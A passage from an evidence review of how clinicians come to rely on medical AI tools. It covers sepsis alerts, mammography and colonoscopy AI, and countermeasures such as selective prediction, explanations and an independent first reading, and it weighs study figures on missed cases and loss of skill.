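One figure from this study seems to bear directly on cases that both the clinician and the model missed. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the finding that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". MedCity News (2021) takes this to mean that the model caught 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, in which case both missed the other 93%. But the sentence could also mean that 7% of all patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and missed by clinicians. That would be about 180 patients, or roughly one in five of those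 the model correctly flagged, which is a much better result. On either reading, the figure concerns how much the model added to clinicians' work and doesn't show whether they became less watchful when no alert came.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found it better than the first at every site. For the comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis, so the study design fixed the share left unflagged at 40%. A hospital can lower the threshold to flag more of these patients, but it will also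 get more false alerts. Even at 60% sensitivity, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The same figures show how little a missing alert should reassure anyone. In the earlier screening example, the lack of a flag reduced the chance of cancer to a ninth. Here it reduces the chance of sepsis only to a little under half:

| | Sepsis among all patients studied | Sepsis among unflagged patients |
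|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.8% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule and each site's sensitivity and specificity. If a hospital reported only that 97% to 99% of unflagged patients did not have sepsis, the model would sound far more reassuring, but that share is high mostly because sepsis is uncommon.

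Some patients with sepsis had no usable score. The model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as unflagged lowers the share of sepsis patients the model warned about from 60% to between 42% and 54%. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that an alert would have made no difference.

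*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston, using a threshold Epic recommended for initial evaluation. The model flagged 62% of the 1,049 sepsis cases in advance, typically two hours before onset. Among patients under 34, it flagged only 35%, though that group had just 54 cases.

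Hospitals can also block useful alerts themselves. To spare staff repeated warnings, many mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after one appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting sepsis alerts for eight hours, the area under the curve for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suspect that early false alerts often suppressed later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A nurse who dismissed the early alert would then receive no second warning, and might take its absence as confirmation that the patient was well.

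### Did clinicians relax when no alert came?

Neither of these 2026 evaluations measured whether staff watch patients less carefully when the system doesn't flag them. At the Boston hospitals, staff never saw the model's scores, so the scores couldn't have influenced them. In the four health systems, staff did receive alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not compare how carefully staff watched flagged and unflagged patients.

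The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model replaced the old one. This is little evidence either way about over-reliance, because all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version. If staff had come to depend on alerts, they might have done so years earlier.

Both evaluations also overlook sepsis that the model missed and clinicians never treated, because they counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. Such a patient would count as healthy, and the lack of an alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis excludes untreated sepsis. The evaluations can still detect sepsis that clinicians recognized late.

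A hospital that first runs the model in the background, as in Boston, could help show whether reliance on alerts delays treatment for patients the model does not flag. Researchers would measure how long unflagged patients with sepsis waited for antibiotics before and after the hospital switched on the alerts. If similar patients waited longer afterward, reliance on the alerts would be one plausible explanation, although a change in staffing or in the mix of patients could have the same effect. To include untreated patients, doctors would also have to review a sample of records in which nobody had suspected sepsis.

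### What happens to the rest of the queue

Software that checks brain scans for bleeding can move suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's list. This helps the patients it flags, but it doesn't give radiologists more time to read scans.

In an invented example, 20 scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. The software flags four, only one of which shows bleeding, and misses another that does. If the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, their average position is 10.5. If the flagged scans go first, they have an average position of 2.5 and the other 16 have an average of 12.5. On average, the flagged patient with bleeding gets a result 48 minutes sooner, and the missed patient gets one 12 minutes later. The missed patient's delay grows if new scans keep arriving, because each newly flagged scan goes ahead of the unflagged ones already waiting.

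A hospital could easily overlook this harm. In this example, if the software flags nine out of ten bleeds, the average wait for a patient with bleeding falls by 42 minutes, and the report on the new system would look excellent. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to calculate the wait separately for patients whose bleeding the software missed. These patients are few, and the hospital would need to follow up all unflagged patients to identify them.

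The delay would occur even if radiologists ignored the flags while reading. Radiologists might also over-rely on the software by searching unflagged scans less carefully, because bleeding is rarer among them. The survey of remote radiologists described earlier asked about this, but such self-reports are weak evidence. A better test would have other radiologists reread a random sample of unflagged scans without knowing the first result, and compare the number of missed bleeds before and after the software arrived.

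In an emergency department, a nurse normally assigns each new patient a level of urgency, and software can suggest one. A patient whose level is too low waits longer, as an unflagged scan does. Unlike with a scan, staff may notice that a waiting patient is getting worse, but only if someone keeps checking. A low level could lead staff to check less often. To test this, a study would need to record how often staff check on patients who look equally ill but have different levels.

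### Why incident reports undercount missed patients

Hospitals learn about many errors from reports that staff file when something goes wrong. A missing alert gives staff much less to report than a false alert, which leaves evidence such as a warning on the screen or a drug the patient didn't need.

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis after reaching a score of only 30 at a hospital where the alert threshold is 37. Reviewers find that a nurse recorded a fast pulse and that the doctor did not respond for five hours. As Karraz and Shahin warned, the record shows only the clinician's oversight. The score may be stored somewhere, but reviewers have little reason to look for it. If they do, they will find no malfunction to report, because the software worked as intended at the threshold the hospital chose, which leaves many patients with sepsis unflagged.

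To attribute the death to over-reliance, the reviewers would also have to show that the doctor would have acted sooner without the software. They can't establish this from one case. The doctor may not know either, because a person is unlikely to remember being influenced by the absence of an alert.

In the ECG studies, false reports were easier to find than missed disorders. Lindow and colleagues could find possible false reports with a text search, but they would have had to reread thousands of ECGs to find the disorders that the software overlooked. Karim and colleagues relied on a doctor who had spent ten years collecting cases of heart attack in which the ECG printout was labelled "normal", with help from contributors across the United States.

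Researchers found the 1,709 unflagged cases of sepsis in Michigan by identifying patients who had sepsis and then checking whether the model had flagged them. Incident reporting, by contrast, normally starts from an error that someone has noticed. A hospital that receives many complaints about false alerts and none about missing ones therefore can't conclude that false alerts are the greater danger.

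## Screening trials, registries and before-and-after studies

Researchers can look for disease that a screening programme missed by starting from the people who turned out to be ill, as the sepsis researchers in Michigan did. They match the programme's list of screened women with a cancer registry to find those who later developed cancers that the screening did not catch. In these studies cancer is as rare as in ordinary work, a missed cancer harms a real patient, and researchers can follow the women for years.

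But most such studies report one detection rate for all women, and that rate can rise while readers miss more of the cancers the AI leaves unflagged, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. Cancers that everyone misses don't count towards the detection rate and surface only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If that share is typical and readers began to overlook 50% more of these visible cancers, the number of interval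 cancers would rise by only about 16%.

### CAD in American screening

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and it spread through American practice before there was much evidence of this kind. In a 2007 study covered by Diagnostic Imaging, Joshua Fenton and colleagues used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammograms to cancer registries. Seven of the 43 facilities they studied had adopted CAD.

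| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is cancer confined to the milk ducts, and some of it would never spread. Only the fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were statistically significant. The mammograms read with CAD included 156 from women with cancer, too few to show whether radiologists missed more or fewer cancers with it.

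The shift from invasive cancer to DCIS is consistent with CAD drawing radiologists' attention to calcium deposits, which it marks well, and away from masses it had not marked, but it could also be due to chance. Fenton suspected that CAD might lead radiologists to "find certain cancers but miss others that are not marked".

Several prominent radiologists rejected the study. Daniel Kopans objected that it was not designed to test whether CAD reduced the number of overlooked cancers. Others pointed out that the software was an older version and that radiologists recall more women when they first use CAD. Robert Nishikawa objected mainly that Fenton had combined the seven facilities with 36 very different ones to conclude that CAD reduced overall accuracy. He said the radiologists who used CAD were more experienced and the patients differed.

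Nishikawa's complaint weakens the conclusion about overall accuracy but not the figures in the table, which compare the same seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD. He also seems to have been wrong about experience. Radiologists with less than ten years' experience read about 27% of the mammograms at the facilities using CAD, compared with 17% at those that never adopted it. Excluding the first three months of CAD use at each facility made little difference to the results.

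The two sides also disagreed about what such a study should measure. Carl D'Orsi of the American College of Radiology had heard that some radiologists looked at the CAD marks first, instead of first reading the mammogram without them as the procedure required. The critics considered this misuse, which gave little evidence about CAD itself. Fenton replied that CAD affects the population through the way radiologists actually use it. Fenton's view is more useful for studying over-reliance, because a tool that is safe only when people follow the instructions can still harm patients.

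Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, then analysed a much larger sample of more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, according to MDedge. Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that specificity was again lower with CAD and sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same. The study addressed the complaint about sample size, but it did not show whether radiologists missed more of the cancers CAD had not marked.

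The consortium's data on digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 show a stronger sign of harm. Overall, sensitivity was 85.3% for 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 87.3% for 129,807 read without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This difference was statistically significant, and it can't be due to different radiologists reading in the two conditions.

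The comparison is still weak evidence of over-reliance. Many of these radiologists read with CAD at some sites and without it at others, so the patients and the workload could have differed. The typical radiologist used CAD for 93% of mammograms, which left few cancers read without it for comparison. The analysis also did not separate cancers that CAD had marked from those it had not, so the additional misses may have had another cause.

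*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial from 2008, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. That result is an average, and the remaining reader may still have searched less carefully than before.

### MASAI

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI as the first randomised trial to use AI in a mammography screening programme. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists locate suspicious findings. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

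Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results for the 105,934 women who took part. (The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.)

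| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Using AI, the radiologists found more cancers and did 44% less reading. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim. Sensitivity rose overall, and the rise was statistically significant. In women with extremely dense breasts, it rose from 60% to 71.1% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Dense tissue can hide a tumour from both people and software, so an increase in cancers missed by both would have been least surprising in these women.

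These good results make it unlikely that AI harmed the women in this trial overall, but they are less informative about cancers the AI scored low. The rates correspond to about 75 more cancers found at screening with AI but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never.

The same reasoning applies to missed cancers. Suppose that low scores led radiologists to miss 20 cancers they would otherwise have found. If one in seven surfaced before the next screening, as the figures above suggest, the trial would have recorded about three more interval cancers, too few to notice among the 82 in the AI group. The sensitivity calculation would have left out the other 17, because it counts only cancers found at screening or in the interval after it.

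The trial's design would allow a more direct test. Women were randomly assigned, so those with low AI scores should be similar in both groups. Researchers could run the software on the control group's mammograms and compare how many cancers radiologists found among low-scoring women with and without AI. They would also have to count cancers from the next screening round. Any loss could still be due to either the AI or the number of readers, since these women had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group.

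### PRAIM: cancers in scans labelled normal

The German PRAIM study did run its software on every mammogram. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The German programme, like the Swedish one, uses two separate readings and a consensus conference.

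The software, from the company Vara, tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, where the tag was visible from the start. It also had a "safety net" for highly suspicious examinations. An alert appeared only if the radiologist judged such a mammogram unsuspicious. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it, and for 59% of the women in this group the other reader did not. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

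The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. That viewer had useful features for difficult cases, such as enlarging all four images at once. The switching left more of the women with cancer in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

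The examinations tagged "normal" can be compared separately:

| Examinations the AI tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsied | 82 women | 86 women |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, which appeared in real patients at real-world cancer prevalence. However, with so few cancers, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

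The other rows also fit poorly with over-reliance. If radiologists took the "normal" tag as reassurance, they should have sent fewer of these women to a consensus conference, but they sent just as many and recalled slightly more. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may be helpful because it prevents needless recalls, but these unadjusted counts show no drop in recalls.

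The choice of viewer may explain part of the gap. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" examination might have switched to the other viewer, which could have moved the cancer into the control group. But some radiologists in the control group had already seen the tag in their worklist, which may have influenced them too and narrowed the gap. The number of interval cancers in each group would help settle this, but Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up.

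The safety net probably prevented many more misses than the "normal" tag could have caused. It appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their judgement in 1,077 of them, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women. The other radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers independently, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that they would otherwise have been missed is too strong. But even if only half depended on the alert, it helped find about 100 cancers, compared with a possible 16 missed because of the tag.

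DCIS accounted for more than half of the adjusted increase in detection, so some of that increase may have brought little benefit. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and follow-up is needed to learn how many of those women had cancer. Any cancers missed this way would be examples of under-reliance.

Radiologists using AI spent a median of 16 seconds on "normal" examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The study did not measure reading times in the control group, so these figures don't show whether the tag shortened the search or the "normal" mammograms were easier to read. Radiologists found only about one cancer per 7,700 "normal" examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group.

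### ScreenTrustCAD: readers who never saw the AI result

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study from 2023, radiologists read the examinations without seeing the AI results. An examination whose AI score was above a set threshold went to consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann and colleagues.

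The radiologists did not know the AI result when they read, so a missing flag could not shorten their search. The study therefore shows how well the software and a radiologist make up for each other's errors, but not whether either would change their reading after seeing the other's result. A hospital that replaces one of two radiologists with AI and shows the AI's marks to the remaining radiologist can't assume the same outcome.

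The French double-reading experiment used the latter arrangement. Sossavi and colleagues set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, but final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Over-reliance was probably not the reason, because the second readers dismissed enough correct AI marks to account for the whole gap.

### The break-even point with measured figures

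The largest measured loss on cancers that AI missed is the Nottingham readers' fall from 71% to 39%. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, the equation for overall sensitivity gives:

loss in overall sensitivity = 0.10 × (71 − 39) = 3.2 percentage points

gain needed on the other 90% of cancers = 3.2 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 3.6 percentage points

In MASAI, overall sensitivity was 6.7 points higher with AI. If the AI missed 10% of cancers and did not affect how readers dealt with them, sensitivity to the other cancers must have risen by about 7.4 points. If readers' sensitivity to those missed cancers instead fell by 32 points, sensitivity to the others must have risen by about 11 points. Both gains are plausible, and the overall figure is consistent with either case.

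The Nottingham results don't necessarily conflict with those of a study the same journal published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. The Nottingham results concern only cancers the AI missed, whereas the later study concerns cancers in general. Pesapane, who describes the two as contradictory, thinks the human reader explains the difference.

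The 10% figure is an assumption. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but only 45.0% of interval cancers. With the mix of cancers in MASAI's control group, about 24% would have scored below 10. If readers' sensitivity for these cancers fell by 32 percentage points, overall sensitivity would fall by 7.7 points, and sensitivity for the other cancers would have to rise by about 10 points to compensate.

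A fall of 32 points is unlikely for this group, however, because radiologists reading without AI would have found only about 40% of these low-scoring cancers, while the Nottingham readers found 71% of theirs. Many of the low-scoring cancers were interval cancers that were not visible at the time. If readers in a screening programme lost the same proportion of what they would have found, the fall would be about 18 points and the overall loss about 4.3 points. These figures are rough because they combine data from two countries and treat every score below 10 as a miss.

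The Nottingham result may also not transfer to ordinary screening because the study had few readers and cancers, and each reader's decision was final. In a programme with double reading, a second radiologist may catch a cancer the first missed, especially if the second reads without AI. But the loss could be larger in ordinary screening if radiologists there place more trust in unflagged mammograms.

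The Norwegian data also suggest an upper limit on how many cancers found at screening could be missed through over-reliance. Radiologists had found these cancers, but 12.9% of them scored below 10. If low scores had led radiologists to overlook all of that group, they would have missed about an eighth of the cancers found at screening. A newer version of the software cut this share to 6.5%, which halves the potential loss. It scored interval cancers no better, so the update doesn't help with cancers that are hard for both radiologists and the software to detect.

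### Loss of unaided skill

The comparisons above use clinicians' performance without AI as a fixed standard, but that standard would fall if regular use of AI made clinicians worse at working without it. Most of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the live video. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

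Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, as Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, after which the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before its introduction with those done without it afterwards.

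| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, working without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, working with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The first two rows contain the 1,443 examinations in the main comparison, with counts from Scimex. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) gives the rate with AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. It remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

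Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says the heavier workload may have caused the decline. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

The last row of the table supports these doubts. If AI helps doctors find adenomas and nothing else had changed, the detection rate with AI should have been higher than the rate before AI was introduced, but it was about three percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. The last two rows are more comparable with each other than with the first, because dates decided who had AI, but the difference between them measures how much AI helped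 rather than how much skill the doctors had lost.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The second period lasted only about three months, during which they alternated between working with and without AI. They may have become used to waiting for AI to mark findings and searched less actively without it. If so, they might recover quickly once they stopped using AI, whereas a real loss of skill should last longer and grow the more they use AI.

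A Norwegian study from 2026 found no clear deterioration or improvement in doctors' unaided performance. According to Life.hu, it covered 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies, far more per doctor than the Polish study. If the colonoscopies were split about evenly between the periods before and after AI was introduced, and most were unaided, a six-point fall should have been visible.

But a comparison over time can also hide a loss of skill. Doctors might have improved through practice or training while AI weakened their unaided search, or later patients might have had more adenomas to find. With only 13 doctors, one or two who changed a great deal could also shift the average. The Norwegian result makes it less likely that AI quickly and inevitably weakens unaided performance, but it doesn't explain the Polish decline. Differences in workload, the doctors' habits or how often they used AI could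 have produced the different results.

A loss of skill would also be hard to see in a study like PRAIM. At least 108 of its 119 radiologists contributed readings to both groups. If using AI had made them less attentive in general, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group as well, and the comparison would have made AI look better than it was.

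## Measures against over-reliance and how they tested

### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

Selective prediction aims to keep wrong advice from misleading clinicians. The software shows a result only when the result is likely to be right, and otherwise tells the clinician to decide alone. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, using the answers clinicians gave without AI and assuming they would answer the same way if they knew the AI had abstained.

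Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. As in Jabbour's earlier experiment with biased models, the patients had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated nine patients from a pool of 45 real cases, deciding whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could need several of these treatments or none.

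The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that Jabbour and colleagues considered harmful. The researchers compared the 135 scores with the true diagnoses and marked 28 as harmful, though about 10% of those 28 were correct. Both groups saw the remaining 107, which were 91% accurate.

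| Decisions about the 28 harmful scores | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite needing it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong scores removed nearly all of the extra overtreatment (commission errors) but left undertreatment (omission errors) about as high as showing them did. The paper's full title says that selective prediction increases false negatives, which is true only in comparison with no AI.

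Hiding a wrong high score removes its encouragement to treat, but the message that replaced a wrong low score seems to have discouraged treatment about as much as the score did. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent. Alternatively, diseases with a visible score may have come to mind more easily than the one without.

The undertreatment result is less certain than it appears in the table. The clinicians also judged how likely each disease was, and in those judgments the share of missed diagnoses rose only from 39% without AI to 46% with hidden scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, was 62% with hidden scores and 63% without AI. The clinicians also always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task may have affected the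 comparison.

On the 107 scores that both groups saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in one group and 83% in the other. Weighting all 135 decisions equally gives an accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with all scores and 77% with selective prediction. A hospital that looked only at this overall accuracy would choose selective prediction and might never notice the patients left untreated as a result. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

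Clinicians who had used decision-support software at work may have been less affected. When scores were hidden, their undertreatment rate was two percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the other clinicians. The comparison was exploratory, and the group that had used such software was older and included more physicians.

The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage that no product has, because the researchers knew the right answers. Real software has to use its own uncertainty estimates to determine when to abstain. If it can't distinguish a cancer from normal tissue, it may give the cancer a low score with high confidence, and would then not abstain.

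### Explaining the prediction

Another approach is to explain each prediction so that the clinician can recognise a bad one. In Jabbour's earlier experiment, heatmaps did little to help clinicians recognise the biased models. Two 2026 studies tested explanations written by language models, and their results seem to conflict.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared how several explanation formats affected radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnostic performance and more appropriate reliance on the model, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, says that reasoning can make the AI's assumptions visible,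 whereas short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence.

The other study, on skin disease, was *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature Medicine* paper. In it, 153 primary-care physicians named up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images.

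Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. The AI's prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* therefore reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. But the eight-point difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the explanation runs from 21 points lower to four points higher.

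Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors, because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. But these physicians were right about one time in nine, so they could have followed wrong advice often and still lost little accuracy, since they would usually have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

The study's measure of deference has a similar problem, because it counts people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such images. At 11.5% accuracy, about three in four physicians would have got all of them wrong even without AI. This may also explain why the "deferential" physicians had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Columbia DBMI's account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, is more cautious about expertise than Zewe's. It describes the effect of persuasive explanations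 as fading sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

The findings may therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest. The physicians still improved greatly with written explanations, and it is uncertain whether they would have done better with the prediction alone. If the difference is real, it could be due to where the explanations came from. The radiologists saw a language model's reasoning for its own suggestion. In the skin study, one model made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it. When the prediction was wrong, GPT-4V could describe features of a harmless mole as signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A justification written afterwards cannot reveal the faulty step that led to the prediction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may also have made it sound more confident.

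Users also need enough knowledge to check an explanation. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, which is harder for a family doctor who rarely recognises the disease. This would fit *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, which found that explanations resembling a dermatologist's own helped dermatologists. But specialist knowledge is not always necessary. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that in a 2023 experiment with chest X-rays, marking the area on which the AI based its prediction improved physicians' accuracy. A marked area may be easier to check than a written explanation.

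In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, 623 members of the public had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with a written explanation and 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. The explanation made people follow the AI more in both situations, but didn't help them judge its advice. In a trial with few AI errors, this would appear as an improvement.

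All of these explanations accompany a prediction, so when the AI misses a nodule, the radiologist has no explanation about that nodule to question. A list of every region the AI had examined might help the radiologist notice a gap, but it might also make an incomplete search look thorough.

### Changing the wording and display

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) compared software that reports when it has found nothing with software that displays nothing in that case. Its four experiments involved a total of 152 people, mostly recruited for course credit and without expertise in mammography. Each person examined 300 mammograms, and the researchers had inserted an image of a cancer into 30 of them. The supposed CAD system correctly flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images.

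In two experiments, a message appeared only beside flagged images. It read "Cancer Present" in one and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, unflagged images also had a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Participants missed the fewest cancers overall when the software displayed "Cancer Present" beside suspicious images and nothing beside the others. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four versions. Participants missed more of the unflagged cancers than the flagged ones, and this gap was larger when every image had a message. A message that no cancer was present therefore seems to have reduced detection more than no message did.

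In these experiments, cancer was present in 10% of all images and in about 5% of unflagged ones (10 of 190), so the absence of a flag was little reason for reassurance. Patterson and Kunar told participants that the software was sometimes wrong but not how often, so participants had no sound basis for deciding how much less carefully to search.

The evidence for definite wording is harder to interpret. When shown only on suspicious images, "Cancer Present" led to fewer misses overall than "Cancer Likely", but a larger gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers. Part of this difference arose because participants shown "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more flagged than unflagged cancers, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. None of the experiments had a group without CAD, so the gap combines the help from correct flags with any harm from missing ones. In the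 chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, changes to the display had small and uncertain effects.

These results are a reason to avoid labels such as "normal" or "no findings" where readers don't need them, although radiologists may respond differently from students. But a radiologist who sees no message may not know whether the software found nothing or failed to run, so the system would have to show that the analysis had finished without reassuring the radiologist about the result.

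### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI result

The message in the selective-prediction experiment was informative because it appeared for only some diseases. An independent first reading avoids this by hiding every result until the clinician has recorded a judgement. It could therefore protect against both omission and commission errors, at least while the clinician is searching.

MASAI, the largest Swedish screening trial, used part of this approach. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, explain that radiologists in the AI group first read each mammogram without the software's marks and then looked at any marks. This may have contributed to the good results, but the trial had no group that saw the marks from the start for comparison. This order also fully protects readers only if they don't know the risk score,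 because a low score can reassure them just as a missing mark can.

Direct comparisons of reading order give mixed results. In Kunar's 2022 laboratory experiments, searching before seeing the computer's marks worked better than seeing the marks first. In the Milan experiment, breast radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they recorded their own assessment first as when they saw the advice first.

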